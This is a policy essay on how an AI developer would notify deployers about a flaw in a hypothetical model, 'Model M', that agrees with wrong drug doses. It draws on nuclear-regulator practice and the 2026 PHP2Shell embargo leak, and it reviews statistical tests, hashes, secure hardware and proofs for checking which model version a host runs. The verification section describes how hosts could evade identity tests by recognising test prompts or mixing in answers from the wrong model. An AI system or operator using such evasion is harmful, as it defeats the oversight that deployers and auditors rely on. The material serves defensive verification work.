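Sector regulators would still have to deal with the deployers. For Model M, the developer could describe the flaw and recommend displaying official doses, and pharmacy regulators would decide whether to require this. The cloud hosts would have to forward the notice to their 700 customers, under a contract or a legal duty. The 300 private copies would remain the weak point, because neither the developer nor a regulator could be sure of reaching them all.

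## What a notice must say and how it reaches deployers

A notice could miss deployments inside other companies' products as well as private copies. The NRC has a list of every licensed reactor, but an AI developer has only a list of accounts. Suppose a software company builds Model M into a dispensing program and sells the program to 200 pharmacies. Model M's developer sees one account, and the pharmacists may not know that the program uses Model M.

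### Where a notice would stop

Suppose Model M's developer sends a notice about the dosing flaw tonight.

The developer has an email address for each of the 1,400 deployers on the floating alias. These deployers will have the corrected version by morning, but they still need the notice so that they can check earlier output. A pharmacy, for example, will want to check the advice it gave last month. However, the notice may not reach anyone who can act on it, because it goes to whoever opened the account, and that may be an engineer who has since left.

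The developer can see from its request logs which of the 600 deployers on the pinned version still call the old model and how often, so it can send reminders to only those accounts. It cannot tell from the logs whether a deployer has added a dose display.

When customers use Model M through a cloud host, the developer can notify only the host. The host knows who these customers are because it bills them, but it may treat the list as a commercial secret. The notice reaches the customers only if the host forwards it.

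When deployers run their own copies of a model, the developer knows who signed a license but may not know who downloaded public weights. A model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face can post a warning on the model's page, and it may have contact details for people who had to request access. But a deployer that downloaded the weights a year ago has little reason to revisit the page, and it may have shared a fine-tuned copy under another name.

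The table puts invented delivery rates on these routes.

| Route | Deployers | Notice arrives | Somebody able to act reads it | Deployers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating alias | 1,400 | 95% | 80% of those | 1,064 |
| Pinned version | 600 | 95% | 80% of those | 456 |
| Cloud host | 700 | 75% | 80% of those | 420 |
| Own copy | 300 | 40% | 80% of those | 96 |
| Total | 3,000 | | | 2,036 |

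The 336 unreached deployers on the floating alias get the repair anyway. The other 628 keep the flaw without knowing it, at least until a host updates its service or the developer withdraws the pinned version. If every deployer named a safety contact, and 95 percent of delivered notices reached somebody able to act, those 628 deployers would fall to about 446. If hosts instead delivered the notice to 95 percent of their customers, the number would fall only to 516. Developers and hosts could make a safety contact a condition of access. Hosts could also keep their customer lists private by forwarding notices themselves and reporting only how many customers had received and acknowledged them.

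There is little public evidence on how well such messages get through, and most of it is indirect. Anthropic's customers waited until September 2025 for a full explanation of faults that had begun on August 5. Flaw reports don't spread much better. According to Longpre and colleagues, a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it to each company.

### The model notice

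The form below is inferred from NRC practice and from what deployers would need to know, and is not a published standard. Its entries are for Model M.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions and access routes affected | The pinned version; the floating alias until 06:00 UTC tomorrow; the same version on all cloud hosts; private copies and models derived from them, unless the owner's tests show otherwise |
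| Triggering conditions | A user confidently states a wrong dose for a drug |
| Observed rate | 96 failures in 192,000 test conversations, or 1 in 2,000 (95 percent range: 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,700), with no system prompt or filter |
| Uses at risk | Any product whose users may ask about medicines |
| Interim measure | Display the official dose range beside every answer about a drug, or block such questions |
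| Lasting fix | The corrected version, available tomorrow on the developer's servers and later from hosts; owners of private copies must install new weights and repeat any fine-tuning |
| Test the deployer can run | Send the 6,000 supplied messages through the finished product and count the replies that agree with the wrong dose; the old version should give about three |
| Reply required | From everyone: can your users ask about medicines? If yes: the version in use, the interim measure and the test result |
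| Deadline | Interim measure within two days; reply within seven |

The notice must give the test conditions along with the rate, because a deployer's own prompt may raise or lower it. The interim measure must be something a deployer can do without the developer's help, since the lasting fix may take a while to arrive on three of the four routes.

Describing the triggering conditions is the difficult part of writing a notice. A pharmacy chain that uses the model cannot protect its customers without knowing what triggers the flaw. But if a particular wording made the model explain how to build a weapon, a notice that included that wording would show readers how to misuse the model.

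### When to publish

Publishing a warning before the fix prevents more injuries than it causes whenever *a* × *s* is greater than *m*. Here *a* is the number of injuries per day among people who meet the flaw by accident, *s* is the share of those injuries that the warning would prevent, and *m* is the number of extra injuries per day caused by people who learn of the flaw from the warning and exploit it. Publishing *d* days before the fix prevents *a* × *s* × *d* injuries and adds *m* × *d*, so the length of the wait doesn't affect which is larger.

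For Model M, *a* is one injury a day. If deployers that handle 60 percent of the wrong-dose conversations add the dose display, and the display prevents half of the injuries there, *s* is 0.3. Hardly anyone would exploit the flaw on purpose, so *m* is close to zero. Keeping the flaw secret for 60 days would therefore allow about 18 injuries that a notice would have prevented. For the weapon wording, *a* is close to zero and *m* could be very large. Nobody knows *m* in advance, partly because it depends on how many people would have found the flaw anyway. But a rough guess is often enough to tell the two cases apart.

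The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction. The policy, dated August 27, 2026, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to cause concrete harm, and that has a feasible technical fix. Most are conventional computer-security weaknesses, but a few of the most severe gaps in a model's safeguards also qualify. Transluce generally tells the developer first and, if the system is publicly available, publishes within 60 days. It waits longer only if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. If the weakness may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them.

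Transluce classifies sycophancy as a behavioral flaw, along with deception, manipulation and most other problems with a model's behavior. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing such flaws. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy helps or harms the public, who might use the information to choose a safer product. The dosing flaw can be fixed in a day and keeping it secret protects nobody, so warning the developer a day or two before publishing would fit the policy well.

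The groups that Transluce says it may warn early do not include deployers. Leaving them out makes sense for a security vulnerability, because 3,000 companies could not keep it secret, but much less sense for the dosing flaw, where the pharmacy chain is the party that can add a dose display.

Transluce wrote the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs according to Transluce's *Governance*, published the standard on December 4, 2025. As Transluce describes the requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Developers and deployers can then see in advance what an evaluator intends to do, but the policy can leave the evaluator a lot of discretion.

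In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's independence rules are too weak to make that discretion safe. The employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage. This criticism matters most for case-by-case decisions, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to give the developer more time. Transluce acknowledges that confidentiality agreements may sometimes prevent it from following its own policy.

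### The PHP leak of October 2026

Software security has much more experience with timed disclosure, but disclosures there still go wrong. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) cites estimates that more than 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. Two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in.

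According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it then. The security team designed several repairs but could not agree on one, because each had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to take over servers through the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The repair then became the top priority.

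The Foundation planned to release the fix on October 22, 72 days after those reports. Until then, everyone who knew was supposed to keep quiet under an embargo. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo.

The secret lasted until about 15:00 UTC on October 20. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the flaws' identification numbers began circulating on forums and social media, with the wrong release time and an inflated severity score but no technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* is about a user who had not known about the restrictions. The Foundation moved the release to October 21. It did not publish immediately, because distributors were still packaging the fix and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Five hours after the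 leak began, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working on real targets. It deleted the video, but copies had spread.

Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built open-source software, then released repaired versions at 07:41 UTC on October 21, more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other security vendors had confirmed attacks. Adermann replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had reported a successful attack. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, agrees with Adermann and adds that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to justify ending it early.

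Barnes is right about the standard, but Lorenc gave another reason that is harder to dismiss. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the flaw itself, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. An attacker who heard the rumor could have done the same. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17, three days before the leak.

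By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaw, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Six days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. It is unclear how much the leak contributed, because mass attacks began only after the patches came out. Many sites went offline as a precaution before the release, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted.

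### What carries over to model behavior

OpenAI led the coalition that responded to the PHP flaws. It described the effort in *Patch the Planet* on the day of the release and proposed a five-stage process for later cases. The middle column below follows the summary in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). The right-hand column is an analogy.

| Stage | OpenAI's plan for software | Counterpart for Model M |
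|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it | The developer confirms the rate and tries the corrected version on reworded dose questions |
| 2 | Distributors, hosting companies and security vendors get a head start | Cloud hosts schedule the new version, and filter makers prepare a dose check |
| 3 | Responders bring in governments | The developer tells medicines and pharmacy regulators |
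| 4 | Maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators | The developer tells the pharmacy chain and other exposed deployers |
| 5 | After the release, responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix | The developer publishes the notice and helps deployers test |

Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide which organizations get early access, based on each one's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. The maintainers and their partners would revisit the timetable if attackers used the flaw, it leaked, a public patch revealed it, or a stalled repair increased the danger. Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about the first of these conditions, so a workable plan would have to define what counts as an attack. OpenAI has left open how long the flaw should stay secret and how to weigh wide early notice against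 the risk of leaks.

Most of this applies directly to a flaw that attackers would want to use, such as the weapon wording. For the dosing flaw, the developer has no reason to go through the middle stages one at a time and should tell hosts, regulators and deployers on the same day.

The value of early notice also depends on what recipients can do with it. *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026) reports that PHP's team told users to update immediately because no complete mitigation existed. A full warning before the fix was ready would have left many site owners to choose between going offline and staying exposed. Model M's deployers, by contrast, could add the dose display on the day they heard.

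Software patches also reveal what they repair, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Replacing the weights behind a floating alias reveals much less, so a developer can repair a flaw first and explain it a few hours later without starting a race between attackers and deployers. Unfortunately, the developer can also repair the flaw without ever telling anyone.

Arghire found that many servers run outdated PHP versions, and old public copies of a model's weights may stay in use indefinitely. If these copies have an exploitable flaw, there may never be a safe time to publish the details. Transluce allows for this by reserving the right to withhold information that would mainly help malicious people, especially when patching the systems isn't feasible.

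PHP's team also warned users about a security release in advance without revealing the flaws. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which the team gave the release's time and severity and reserved the right to publish early. An AI developer could do the same so that deployers on a pinned version can set aside staff for retesting.

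Model notices would need their own numbering. Software flaws receive a shared identifier, called a CVE number, that lets people match one company's warning to another's. OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers excludes model behavior, including jailbreaks and false statements, and directs such reports to other channels. Without a shared number, a pharmacy chain that received messages about Model M from the developer, a host and a software supplier would have to work out whether they described one flaw or three. The notice should also carry a revision number, because a first fix can fail. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of PHP's new patches completed an earlier, incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

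### Too many notices, and when to require a reply

Every notice competes with others for attention. Lorenc says Chainguard has been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. In April 2026, according to the software company Ivanti, NIST stopped analyzing every vulnerability in its national database in detail, after submissions rose by 263 percent. Supporters of a national AI flaw database cite the NIST database as their precedent.

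Recipients are falling behind too. WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity* quotes figures showing that organizations fully repaired 26 percent of critical software vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. The typical organization also had 50 percent more critical vulnerabilities, which probably explains part of the decline, though the figures don't prove this. Attackers can be much faster. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream describes one who built a working attack nine hours after a flaw became public.

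Listing the uses at risk first in a notice would save deployers most of the time they would otherwise spend on it. Suppose 200 of Model M's 3,000 deployers have users who ask about medicines. If every deployer spends two hours on the notice, the total is 6,000 hours. If the other 2,800 can see that they are unaffected and finish in five minutes, the total is about 633 hours. A minor flaw may not justify even five minutes of every deployer's time. The developer could list it on a web page or in a monthly summary, much as the NRC uses information notices for matters that need no reply.

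The developer does not know which 200 deployers those are, because it generally cannot see what a product is for. If it asked only affected deployers to respond, it could not distinguish the pharmacy chain failing to respond from the tutoring service having no need to. The notice above therefore includes one yes-or-no question for every deployer. Deployers could answer it in advance by declaring their uses when they open an account, but those declarations would go out of date.

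A notice should require a longer written reply only when the flaw could cause serious harm and the deployer has information that nobody else can get. The developer should not ask its direct customers which version they call, since its own logs show this, but it must ask whether the pharmacy chain has added the dose display. Whoever sends the notice, and whatever their legal authority, they should treat a missing reply as a sign that the deployer is unprotected. For Model M, the developer could wait until the eighth day, telephone the accounts with the most traffic among those that have not replied, and give pharmacy regulators the names of any that have declared a medical use and still do not answer.

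## Checking which model version a deployment runs

The notice for Model M includes a question for exposed deployers about which version they use. The pharmacy chain can only repeat what its supplier told it, because the weights are on someone else's machines. The chain can see only the model name in its own software and the text that comes back over the network. By contrast, when a nuclear plant reports that it has replaced a valve, an inspector can read the number on the valve.

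### What a version name leaves open

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider may run under an advertised model name: a smaller model when the servers are busy, a more heavily compressed copy, a cheaper system prompt, less reasoning before each answer, or a saved answer to a similar earlier question. Each saves the provider money, and customers cannot detect it from the text if it happens only occasionally. Substitutions can also happen by mistake, as when Anthropic sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers in 2025.

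Model names also do not correspond one-to-one with weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, several names often lead to the same weights, such as a "latest" alias, a dated version and a free tier. A host can also point an old name at new weights. In January 2026, the host Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced the change in its public changelog, where Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found the entry after the test they describe in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* had detected the change. A deployer that had chosen the old name for its stability, and did not read the changelog, would have been running a different model without knowing it.

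### How a statistical identity test works

A deployer can compare the service's answers with answers from a model it trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out a four-step procedure that later researchers still use as a baseline.

1. Choose prompts. In their main experiments, they used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
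2. Sample answers. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the service, with the same settings. For a model with public weights, the reference can be a copy on the tester's own machine.
3. Compute a distance. The tester takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. If *A* is the average number of matches between two reference answers, *B* the average between two answers from the service, and *C* the average between one of each, the distance is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
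4. Compare the distance with chance. The tester mixes all 500 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 250, and computes the distance again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a distance can arise when there is no real difference.

Suppose *A* and *B* are both 12 matches out of 50 positions and *C* is 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If only four of the 1,000 random splits produce a distance of 6 or more, a distance that large would occur by chance about 0.4 percent of the time, and the tester can conclude that the service is not running the reference model in the same way.

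Gao and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of 5 percent in their simulations. Their test's median detection rate was 77.4 percent for models they had compressed or altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in the text. The test always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but it detected a switch between two closely related models in Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. Model M's corrected version is very closely related to the flawed one, so the Llama result is the better guide to how often the test would tell them apart.

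In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test cannot show whether the company had compressed the model, changed its settings or replaced it.

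### Cheaper tests since 2025

A deployer has to repeat the test to notice silent changes, and running the 2024 method every hour is expensive. Later methods need much less text.

| Test | What the tester reads | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 a year |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
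| Tied first words | The first word of each answer | 0.9 | $2.20 a year |
| One-word answers | One word per question | 7.3 percent error | $0.21 per model |

A token is a word or part of a word. In the first three rows, accuracy is the chance that the test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so guessing would get 0.5. The costs in those rows are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The third row comes from a larger set of models than the first two, so comparisons with it are only approximate.

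The method in the second row uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some services return with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log probabilities at two different times. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities.

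They used the method to watch 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, though one of the hosts that declined, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

The method is less reliable at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and alters a model's weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does. If Model M's developer repaired the dosing flaw with LoRA, a deployer might see no change even though the new version was running.

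Chauvin and colleagues later developed a test that doesn't need the probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model starts its answer to most prompts with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model may start with either. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The tester finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and later asks each one three more times. Even in an unchanged model, a prompt with two evenly tied words will produce the same word all three times in one out of four checks. All five prompts will do so together in only about 1 in 1,000. Daily checks over 23 days found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services, including Together AI's redirected Mistral model. About a fifth of the services in a larger sample had no usable prompts.

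Both of these methods detect change. Bruckner identifies the model by asking it for things like a random number, a color or an animal, in four languages. Models don't answer such questions randomly, and each gives some answers more often than other models do. The 7.3 percent in the table is the error rate at the setting where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors. With only about 120 questions, the rate rises to 10.6 percent. In 10 of 34 cases where two hosts offered the same model, the two hosts' answers differed at least as much as those of different models normally do.

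An error rate of 7.3 percent is too high to justify accusing a host because of a failed test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services run the wrong model. The test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 services that run the right one, so most accusations would be wrong. The rate also comes from comparing different models, and it would probably be higher for two versions of Model M. A failed test is a good reason to ask the host questions or run a more sensitive test.

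The problem is much more common among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model services from three companies that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. A pharmacy that bought Model M from such a company could not rely on the developer's notice, because the pharmacy might be using a different model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller can also switch models after a service has passed a check.

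Agents are harder to test with these methods. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that agent services often return only a structured action, such as a command to run, and that the provider's hidden prompts alter the wording of any text they do return.

### Hashes, secure hardware and proofs

An investigator can run statistical tests without the host's help, but the results can only raise or lower the probability that a deployment runs a given model version. Stronger evidence requires access to the weights or some cooperation from the host.

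For downloaded weights, the deployer can use a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole file. Changing even one number in the weights will almost certainly change the hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the corrected version, a deployer can compare it with the hash of its own file. This takes little effort and is the closest equivalent to reading the number on the valve. A match confirms that the corrected file is on the disk, but the deployer still has to check that its servers load that file. Fine-tuning or compressing the weights also changes the hash, even if the repair survives.

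A host can also use secure hardware to let customers check the model version. The processor runs the model in a protected area and uses a key built into the chip to sign a record of the software it loaded. If the record includes a hash of the weights, a customer can compare it with the developer's hash. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured how much such a system slowed a small Llama model on an Nvidia H200 chip. Running in protected mode slowed the model because data had to pass between protected and ordinary memory, but the slowdown shrank as inputs became longer and the chip handled more requests at once. Producing the signed record did not slow the model.

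Song objects that this moves the customer's trust to the chip maker, whose keys and firmware could have weaknesses, and that it works only on certain chips. The objection is reasonable if the customer suspects sophisticated fraud. But a pharmacy chain that mainly wants to know whether its host has installed an update would gain a lot from even an imperfect signed record. A signed statement without secure hardware is weaker evidence, because the customer has to trust the host.

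Another approach is to repeat the computation. With *TOPLOC*, the host sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a checker with the same weights recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint. It made no errors in its developers' tests. *TensorCommitments* (2026) avoids rerunning the whole model and adds less than 1 percent to the host's work for a single pass. A customer of a closed model cannot repeat the computation without the weights and the hidden prompt, but an auditor could if the developer provided both.

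The strongest evidence is a mathematical proof that particular weights produced a particular answer. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that identifies the weights without revealing them, and the host then supplies proofs that anyone can check against that commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system of this kind, FlashProve, on November 2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model normally.

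*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as the model takes to generate it, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request on a model with 32 billion parameters. FlashProve hides the weights, so a developer could use it for a closed model, but by default each proof covers only one token. Sable covers the whole reply, but about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Proving times have fallen quickly. An older system needed 803 seconds for one 2,048-token prompt on a model with fewer than 16 billion parameters, according to the comparison in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

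Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behavior slightly. For one model, Solberg found that the whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. A proof would therefore apply to a slightly different version of Model M. If a flaw appears once in 2,000 conversations, someone would have to measure that rate again on the version the host can prove it is running.

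At Sable's price, proving all 40,000 of Model M's daily wrong-dose conversations would cost about $2,560 a day, if each used 4,096 tokens and Model M were the same size as Solberg's model. A deployer could instead pick 44 past answers at random and ask for proofs of those, which would cost about $3. If the host still sent one request in ten to the old version, the deployer would have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one answer that the host could not prove. The host cannot prepare for the check, because it learns which answers the deployer has chosen only after it has given them.

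Song proposes checking random parts of each computation instead, which lets the host keep its usual arithmetic. With the default settings, a host could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. The check can still expose a host that replaces the whole model, but it would miss some partial substitutions.

### A changed model may still have the flaw

None of these methods shows that Model M has stopped agreeing with wrong doses. An identity test would flag an update that changed only the model's tone. Even with proof that the corrected version is running, a test for the flaw itself is needed to show that the correction works.

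The test could also miss a repair that affects only conversations about medicines, because such a repair might barely change how the model continues a Wikipedia article. But Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on computer code noticeably changed its answers on Wikipedia text, so a narrow repair will often be visible in text on other subjects. A deployer could improve its chances of detecting the medicine repair by including questions about doses among the prompts.

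Deployers of a closed model have no trusted copy to compare it with. They can save answers from the service today and compare next month's answers with them. This shows whether the service has changed, but not whether it was running the right model when the first answers were saved.

A host could also recognize test questions and send only those to the correct model. The letter "x" is easy to spot, and Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Everyday questions like Bruckner's are harder to pick out. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a subtler method, in which the provider randomly mixes answers from the right and wrong models. Under the distance formula, if a fraction *f* of the answers comes from the wrong model, the distance falls to *f*² of its full value. If one answer in ten comes from the wrong model, the distance falls to a hundredth, which a test with ten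 answers per prompt would almost certainly miss.

With a safety repair, a host is probably more likely to be slow or make a mistake than to evade the update deliberately, because it gains little by secretly keeping an old version of the same model. Ordinary statistical tests are good at finding a host that has simply not updated. Compression saves the host money every day, so a deployer has more reason to ask for a signed record or a proof when checking for it.

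### What Model M's deployers could check

| Route | What a deployer can establish alone | What needs cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Floating alias (1,400) | Whether the answers changed when the developer said they would | The developer has to show which version is now running |
| Pinned version (600) | Whether the old and new names give different answers | The developer has to show which weights each name leads to |
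| Cloud host (700) | Whether the host's answers match those from the developer's own servers | The host has to disclose compression and hidden prompts, or supply a signed record |
| Own copy (300) | Which file its servers load | The developer has to publish the hash |

Deployers on the floating alias have to act first, because the notice says the alias will move to the corrected version at 06:00. Any who want a direct comparison have to save answers from the old version before then. A deployer that misses the deadline can use the pinned version as a reference for as long as the developer offers it.

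Customers of cloud hosts can use the developer's own service as the reference if they can buy access to it. The 700 customers do not each need to run the test. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a trusted auditor that checks a model's identity on behalf of users, customers or regulators. Model M's developer could give such an auditor reference access, and the auditor could test each host regularly and publish the results. The auditor should use ordinary customer accounts so that the host cannot tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's.

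The 300 deployers with their own copies are the hardest to notify, but they can check their version most exactly. Once the developer publishes the hash, a deployer that runs the weights unaltered can confirm in minutes that it has installed the corrected file. The many deployers that fine-tune their copies can use the hash to prove only that they started from the corrected file.

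## Testing a fix and closing the issue

For both nuclear plants and Model M, closing a shared issue means asking whether everyone made the change and whether it solved the problem.

Under the NRC's current directive, the generic issues program tracks an issue until licensees have acted and inspectors have verified the work. If the responsible office concludes that no new requirement is needed, it must explain why in a memorandum.

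An earlier draft of the directive was stricter about whether the change worked. *Pilot Study for Draft Management Directive 6.4* (Travers, 1999) set out separate stages for implementation and verification. A plant finished implementation when it told the NRC that it had made the changes, but verification ended only after inspectors had reported and NRC staff had judged the changes adequate. Staff did not have to inspect every plant, but a plant that failed would face an order and a second inspection. Under the NRC's 2005 version, the reactor office also had to monitor operating data for evidence that the fixes were effective. The inspection step in the current directive mentions only whether the changes were completed.

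The history of sump strainers shows why the difference matters. When a cooling pipe breaks in a reactor, water collects at the bottom of the containment building, and pumps send it back through a strainer to cool the core. The escaping steam also tears insulation off nearby equipment, and enough insulation can clog the strainer. The NRC declared this an unresolved safety issue, A-43, in 1979 and resolved it in October 1985. NRC's *Containment Emergency Sump Performance* records that the staff revised the guidance for future plants but only recommended it to operating ones. On July 28, 1992, a valve opened during a restart at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden, and steam stripped off 440 pounds of insulation. The plant's owner had calculated that the strainers would need no flushing for the first ten hours of an accident, but NRC's *Partial Plugging of Suppression Pool Strainers at a Foreign BWR*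 (1992) reports that a pump showed signs of trouble after about an hour. The operators flushed the strainers and shut the reactor down safely.

The NRC then reconsidered its conclusion after new research found that a broken pipe could produce more and finer debris than earlier studies had assumed. In 1996 the agency opened a new issue, GSI-191, for pressurized-water reactors. Every such plant in the United States enlarged its strainers, but NRC's *Background Discussion and Technical Issues* says that licensees often made changes before anyone had tested whether they were adequate. Inspectors checked at every operating plant that the company had done the work it had promised, while other staff were still finding faults in the tests meant to show that the work was enough. In one test program, the pipe leading to the nozzle was too narrow in places, so the jet was much weaker than the testers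 had assumed.

The agency closed GSI-191 in July 2019, 40 years after it opened A-43. In 2008 a member of the review team had formally objected that the agency was checking compliance rather than whether it had solved the safety problem. A panel replied that compliance with the rules is presumed to ensure adequate safety. That presumption is reasonable when the rules reflect the hazard, but in 1985 a plant could comply with every rule and still have strainers that might clog. Model M has no equivalent rule, so nobody could presume it safe just because its deployers had installed the update.

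### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose testers run *n* independent conversations and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate.

Model M showed the flaw in 1 in 2,000 conversations before the repair, so 200 clean conversations are almost no evidence that the repair worked. The unrepaired model would produce the same result about 90 percent of the time. The upper limit on the flaw's rate would be 3/200, or 1 in 67, which is thirty times the old rate. Testers need about 6,000 clean conversations to rule out the old rate, and about 60,000 to show that the repair has cut it at least tenfold, to below 1 in 20,000.

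The larger test, which requires 60,000 conversations without a failure, would often reject good repairs. A repair that cut the failure rate exactly tenfold would produce three failures on average and have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Even a hundredfold reduction would pass only 74 percent of the time. Testers can reject fewer good repairs by allowing a few failures and running more conversations.

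| Failures allowed | Conversations needed to exclude 1 in 2,000 | Conversations needed to exclude 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 12,600 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 15,500 | 155,000 |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 6,000 clean conversations but would extend the test to 9,500 after one failure, an unrepaired model has about an 8 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. Repeated attempts cause a bigger problem. If a developer runs the 6,000-conversation test on ten useless corrections, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. The developer should therefore retest the passing correction on new conversations.

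Testers also need to have the answers marked, usually by another AI model because there are so many. If the marker misses one failure in five, testers need 7,500 clean conversations instead of 6,000. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will produce about six false alarms in 6,000 conversations, twice the number of real failures expected from the unrepaired model. People should read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest.

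### Near-duplicate prompts and pooled tests

These figures assume that the conversations are independent, but test conversations rarely are. Testers can easily write one question about each of 60 drugs and have software reword each question 100 times. If Model M always agrees with wrong doses of one drug in 2,000 and never with wrong doses of the others, the test has only a 3 percent chance of including that drug, however many rewordings it uses.

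Usually the dependence is only partial. If testers write *m* versions of each situation, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same situation, then *n* conversations count as roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 300 situations, 20 versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, 6,000 conversations count as about 570. If none of them showed the flaw, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 190, and the testers could not exclude the old rate. Testers should report the number of distinct drugs and situations along with the total number of conversations.

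Pooling results across deployers can help if they don't all run the same test. The model notice gives every deployer the same 6,000 messages. If 200 deployers have users who ask about medicines, they would run 1.2 million conversations but test only 6,000 different messages. The developer could instead write 60,000 different messages and give each deployer 300. Each deployer would do a twentieth of the work, and if none saw a failure, the combined result would support a tenfold reduction.

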